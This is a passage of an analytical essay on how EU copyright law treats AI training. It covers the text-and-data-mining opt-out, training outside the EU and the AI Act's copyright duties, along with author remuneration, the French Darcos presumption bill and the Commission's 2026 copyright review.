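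Neither the Code nor any of the rulings described above settles this point. The photographer can reduce the risk by licensing the picture on the condition that the magazine reserves the rights to it on its site. That is realistic for a large agency but much less so for a freelancer who needs the commission. She can also put a reservation in the picture's metadata, which helps if the magazine's software preserves it and the crawler reads it.

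If the magazine had used the picture without permission, she could also argue that the exception does not apply, because it covers only lawfully accessible works. The outcome would still be uncertain, because Szpunar's limit, as Cornelißen describes it, concerns obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, and an ordinary magazine with a single unlicensed picture does not seem obviously illegal.

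She would also have trouble finding out what had happened. The company's public summary would name the magazine's domain only if it was among the top 10% of those scraped, and would not list individual pictures. A registry with fingerprints would help most, because the company could use it to match the magazine's copy to her reservation before training.

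## Why the opt-out gives authors limited protection

Even a reservation that every crawler can read helps an author only where EU law governs the copying. Suppose a novelist in Lyon reserves her rights in some chapters on her website. An American company copies them onto servers in Texas, trains a model there and sells access to it in France. Copyright is territorial, so French law governs copying in France and US law governs copying in Texas. US law has no equivalent of Article 4(3), so the novelist's claim over the Texas copies would depend on American rules, including fair use.

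Recital 106 of the AI Act is meant to close this gap. It extends the duty to have a copyright policy to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the training takes place, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under laxer rules. In an Opinion that Dusollier co-drafted, the European Copyright Society expresses doubts about the recital, noting that it arguably goes further than the article it supports and might displace the territoriality of copyright.

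That conflict is avoidable. The EU often sets conditions for products made elsewhere. It can require a company that sells a model in France to have respected European opt-outs when training it in Texas, without treating the Texan copies as infringements of French copyright. The AI Office could then act against a company with an inadequate policy, but the novelist would still have no French claim over the training. She might have a French claim if the model had memorised her chapters and the company made copies of the model in France.

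The drafters also accuse the Commission of "side-stepping the issue" through the Code of Practice. The December 2024 draft of the Code that they examined called for a copyright policy covering every phase of a model's development, including data collection, and so indirectly covered training abroad. This works for companies that sign the Code, but others can still argue that recital 106 goes beyond what the Act itself requires.

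### Data that someone else collected

The duties in Article 53 bind providers of models, who often train on data that another organisation gathered. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, scrapes web pages into an archive that anyone can download, and LAION prepares data sets. The drafters point out that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models do not cover such activities. Copyright law still applies to them, but the AI Office cannot demand a copyright policy from these organisations or fine them for lacking one.

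The developer who uses the archive needs a policy of its own, which partly closes the gap. According to the European Commission, the developer's public summary should also list the large public data sets it used. The novelist could therefore learn that a model was trained on a particular archive. She would still have to find out whether her chapters were in it and whether she had reserved her rights before the archive's crawler ran. The Code's commitment on robots.txt is little help to her, since it applies to the crawlers that signatories use.

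Companies can also use a data set compiled under the research exception, such as LAION's, for commercial products. The drafters think existing law deals with this case because LAION's data set only lists where the pictures are, so a company that wants to train on them must rely on Article 4 or, if the rightholder has opted out, a contract. The drafters consider this a proportionate balance between research and copyright.

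That is convincing for a list of links, but it does not help when researchers hand over a finished model. A company that takes over a university's model may never have to copy any pictures, so it needs no exception and there is no copying for the opt-out to prevent. As a partial safeguard, the Directive bars an organisation from using the research exception if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. This stops a developer from running a captive laboratory, but not from using a model that a university has released to everyone.

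### Fines and damages

Where the AI Act does apply, the Commission can fine a provider up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million. The maximum fine is therefore EUR 300 million for a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion, and EUR 15 million, or 7.5% of turnover, for a company with a turnover of EUR 200 million.

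The power to fine is recent. Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission told Parliament that the AI Office would have effective enforcement powers only from August 2026.

Authors receive none of this money, and the Act gives them no claim for damages. A novelist who wants compensation has to sue under national copyright law and prove that the company copied her work. The Commission points out that she keeps her existing remedies, such as Article 8 of the EU's enforcement directive, which lets a court order disclosure of information about an infringement. But courts make such orders within infringement proceedings, so she needs enough evidence to bring a case before she can request one.

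The drafters suggest looking at competition law, where customers who sue a cartel can rely on an authority's decision that it existed and only have to prove their own loss. The comparison is useful but incomplete. Unlike a cartel decision, which establishes the wrong that raised the customer's price, a decision that a company's copyright policy was inadequate does not establish that the company copied a particular novel. Authors would benefit only if the AI Office's findings identified the sources concerned, or if the law also gave claimants access to training records.

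### Who gets paid after an opt-out

An opt-out can also be fully effective without benefiting the author. Article 4(3) leaves the choice to the rightholder, and a novelist who has transferred her rights to a publisher may no longer be the rightholder for the published book. She may then be unable to opt out herself if the publisher does not. A publisher that does opt out can then sell an AI company permission to train on the book. The Opinion reports that publishers, producers and collective management organisations are sending authors new contracts to secure training rights, which they aim to license to technology companies.

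Article 18 of the 2019 Copyright Directive entitles authors and performers to "appropriate and proportionate remuneration" when they license or transfer their exclusive rights. It belongs to the part of the Directive that Dusollier found most promising in her 2020 article. She also led the drafting of the European Copyright Society's 2020 comment on Articles 18 to 22, "in collaboration with" Lionel Bently, Martin Kretschmer, Marie-Christine Janssens and Valérie-Laure Benabou. The comment is therefore probably closer to her own views than the Opinion, which lists six drafters on equal terms.

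The 2020 comment treats "appropriate" and "proportionate" as separate requirements. Pay is appropriate if it is fair by the sector's standards, and proportionate if it rises with the publisher's returns. A lump sum is therefore acceptable only in limited cases. A buy-out, in which a publisher pays once for all rights and every possible use, does not qualify as appropriate. On this reading, a publisher that sells training licences year after year could not rely only on a fee it paid the novelist in 2015.

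A publisher that sells AI training rights may not own them. According to the comment, some member states forbid authors to transfer rights in modes of exploitation that are still unknown. A novelist who signed a contract in one of those states in 1995 could argue that AI training was unknown then, so the contract did not transfer the right to it.

Two neighbouring provisions could matter as much as Article 18. Under Article 19, publishers must report their revenues from a work to its author at least once a year. When they exploit works in bundles, the comment recommends that they disclose the total and how they divide it. Authors would need the same information about an AI licence. Article 20 lets authors claim more if the agreed pay turns out to be disproportionately low. The comment gives the example of cable television. In many countries, performers' pay for retransmission was set when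 cable hardly mattered and became far too low as cable grew. AI licensing could develop in the same way. However, member states may lift the reporting duty for contributions that are not significant, and authors who complain risk being blacklisted by the companies they depend on for work.

The Opinion applies Article 18 to AI through three principles:

- Authors and performers should receive appropriate and proportionate pay for exploitation at every relevant stage, from training to the commercial use of the model and of generated content similar to their works.
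- A producer that licenses a collection as training data must ensure such pay for the people whose works are in it.
- A rightholder that opts out and then sells a mining licence should pass on some of the proceeds to the authors and performers who transferred or licensed their rights to it.

The duty to share licence fees follows fairly easily from Article 18, because the author has a contract with the rightholder and there is money to divide. Paying authors at every stage is harder to derive from it. If nobody has reserved the rights and a company mines the work under Article 4, there is no licence fee to share. A generated song that merely resembles another also doesn't normally use any of the original songwriter's rights. On these points, the principle looks more like a proposal for new law than an interpretation of Article 18.

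### How small the payments could be

The drafters concede that the payment to each author might be "rather minimal" or hard to determine when a company trains on massive numbers of works. In a hypothetical example, a news publisher licenses an archive of 2 million articles for EUR 10 million and passes on 20% to the journalists, or EUR 1 per article. A journalist who wrote 300 articles receives EUR 300, and a freelancer who wrote five receives EUR 5, possibly less than it costs to find her and make the transfer. If the publisher passed on half of the fee, she would receive EUR 12.50. With the same fee and a 20% share, a book publisher with 50,000 titles would pay EUR 40 per title.

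For this reason, the drafters want the EU and its member states to look into other forms of compensation. One is a residual remuneration right, a claim to payment that authors keep after transferring all their other rights. In the version described in the 2020 comment, authors cannot waive the right or transfer it, except on death or to a collective management organisation that administers it. The organisation collects the money directly from the companies that exploit the works, even if those companies have already cleared the rights with the producer. EU law has provided such a right for the rental of films and sound recordings since 1992.

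With a right of this kind, authors would no longer depend on the publisher's accounts, but the right would not increase the total. Extending it to works that companies mine without a licence would also be legally difficult, because under recital 17 of the Directive, member states should not compensate rightholders for uses under the mining exceptions. The reason given in the recital is that research does limited harm. That hardly applies to commercial AI, but a national legislator would still have to explain why it was departing from the text.

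The drafters also mention the collective schemes that several member states already have and, outside copyright, contributions by AI companies to cultural funds or to the sectors affected. A fund avoids the cost of sending millions of people a few euros each. But it also breaks the link between use and payment, so a novelist whose books were in the training data might receive nothing while a theatre festival gets a grant. That is fairer if the payment is meant to support professions that AI has harmed than if it is meant as a price for copying.

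### Proposals to change the rules

Others would change the exception itself. In a July 2025 study for the European Parliament, Nicola Lucchi, who had argued alongside Tim Dornis that mining does not cover generative uses, urged the EU to move to an opt-in. Companies would then need permission before training on protected works, and authors who had never heard of robots.txt would be protected without having to act. Most disputes about how, where and when authors must reserve their rights would also disappear.

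Nobody can find the owners of much of what is on the web, such as old forum posts and unsigned photographs, so an opt-in would shut out these works even where the owner would not have minded. It would also favour companies that can afford to license whole archives over start-ups and public laboratories. It would not change the novelist's position towards her publisher, since whoever holds the rights would still give the permission.

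According to the European Commission, the European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 described the current framework as insufficient and called for full enforcement, more transparency, easier voluntary licensing and fair remuneration. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which agreed with the general aim and promised to "explore the need" for new measures. Voluntary licensing also depends on opt-outs that work, because a company has little reason to pay for a work it can mine for free.

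In France, a bill by Senator Laure Darcos addresses the problem of proof. Under its single article, as quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), a civil court would have to presume that an AI provider used a protected work if some evidence from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving otherwise. If a chatbot could summarise an obscure novel chapter by chapter, for example, its provider would have to show that the novel was not in the training data.

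An opinion piece, Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), objects that this requires providers to prove a negative, which is impossible, and that it would multiply litigation and penalise French AI companies. The first objection is only partly convincing. Only the provider can search the training data, but a search may miss excerpts and paraphrases, and a company that did not keep its data cannot search it at all. Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA* (2026) notes that the digital industry has also warned that some models could leave France, but has not named any.

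The bill's main limitation is that it would establish only that a work was used, not that the use was unlawful. A provider could admit to training on the novel and still invoke Article 4, and the dispute would return to whether there was a valid reservation.

The Sénat passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, has twice failed to vote on it. Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, reported that LaScam, a French authors' society, protested on 11 June, before the sitting had ended, that deputies would not examine the text. Burnod also reported that the Assemblée's culture committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November. The next day, deputies ran out of time before voting, so the bill is not law.

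Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations, is among those who want to keep the exception as it is. One argument is that Article 4 also covers search tools, medical research by companies and much other analysis that does not compete with authors, and a change aimed at chatbots could easily restrict these uses too. Another is that the rules for model providers are so new that nobody yet knows how well they will work when the AI Office enforces them. Waiting would answer some of the questions about reservations, but it would do little about training abroad or authors who have signed away their rights, because better enforcement of the opt-out addresses neither problem.

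### The Commission's review

The Commission is considering copyright reform and, on 13 May 2026, opened a call for evidence on a "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation", according to *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European Copyright* by OPI, the Greek copyright organisation. The Commission's official notice, *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026), describes possible "targeted measures" alongside an evaluation of the 2019 Copyright Directive. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) adds that the Commission will examine whether rightholders can find out enough about training data and whether AI licensing needs further help. A more detailed consultation opened in September, with a deadline of 3 November. It covered the use of protected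 content in AI and the relationship between copyright and research, among other subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

A group of member states led by Germany wants the EU to revise its copyright rules so that AI companies have to pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). That would go beyond the opt-out, which lets rightholders refuse mining of their works but doesn't guarantee anyone payment. Reports differ on the group's size. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) counted 11 countries on 17 November, *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026) counted 15 on 20 November, and the Satellifacts report counted 13 on 3 December.

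MLex expects any proposal in early 2027, while OPI says only that it could come that year. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. The Commission proposed the current Directive in September 2016, and member states had until June 2021 to put it into national law. At the same pace, a proposal from early 2027 would take effect in late 2031.
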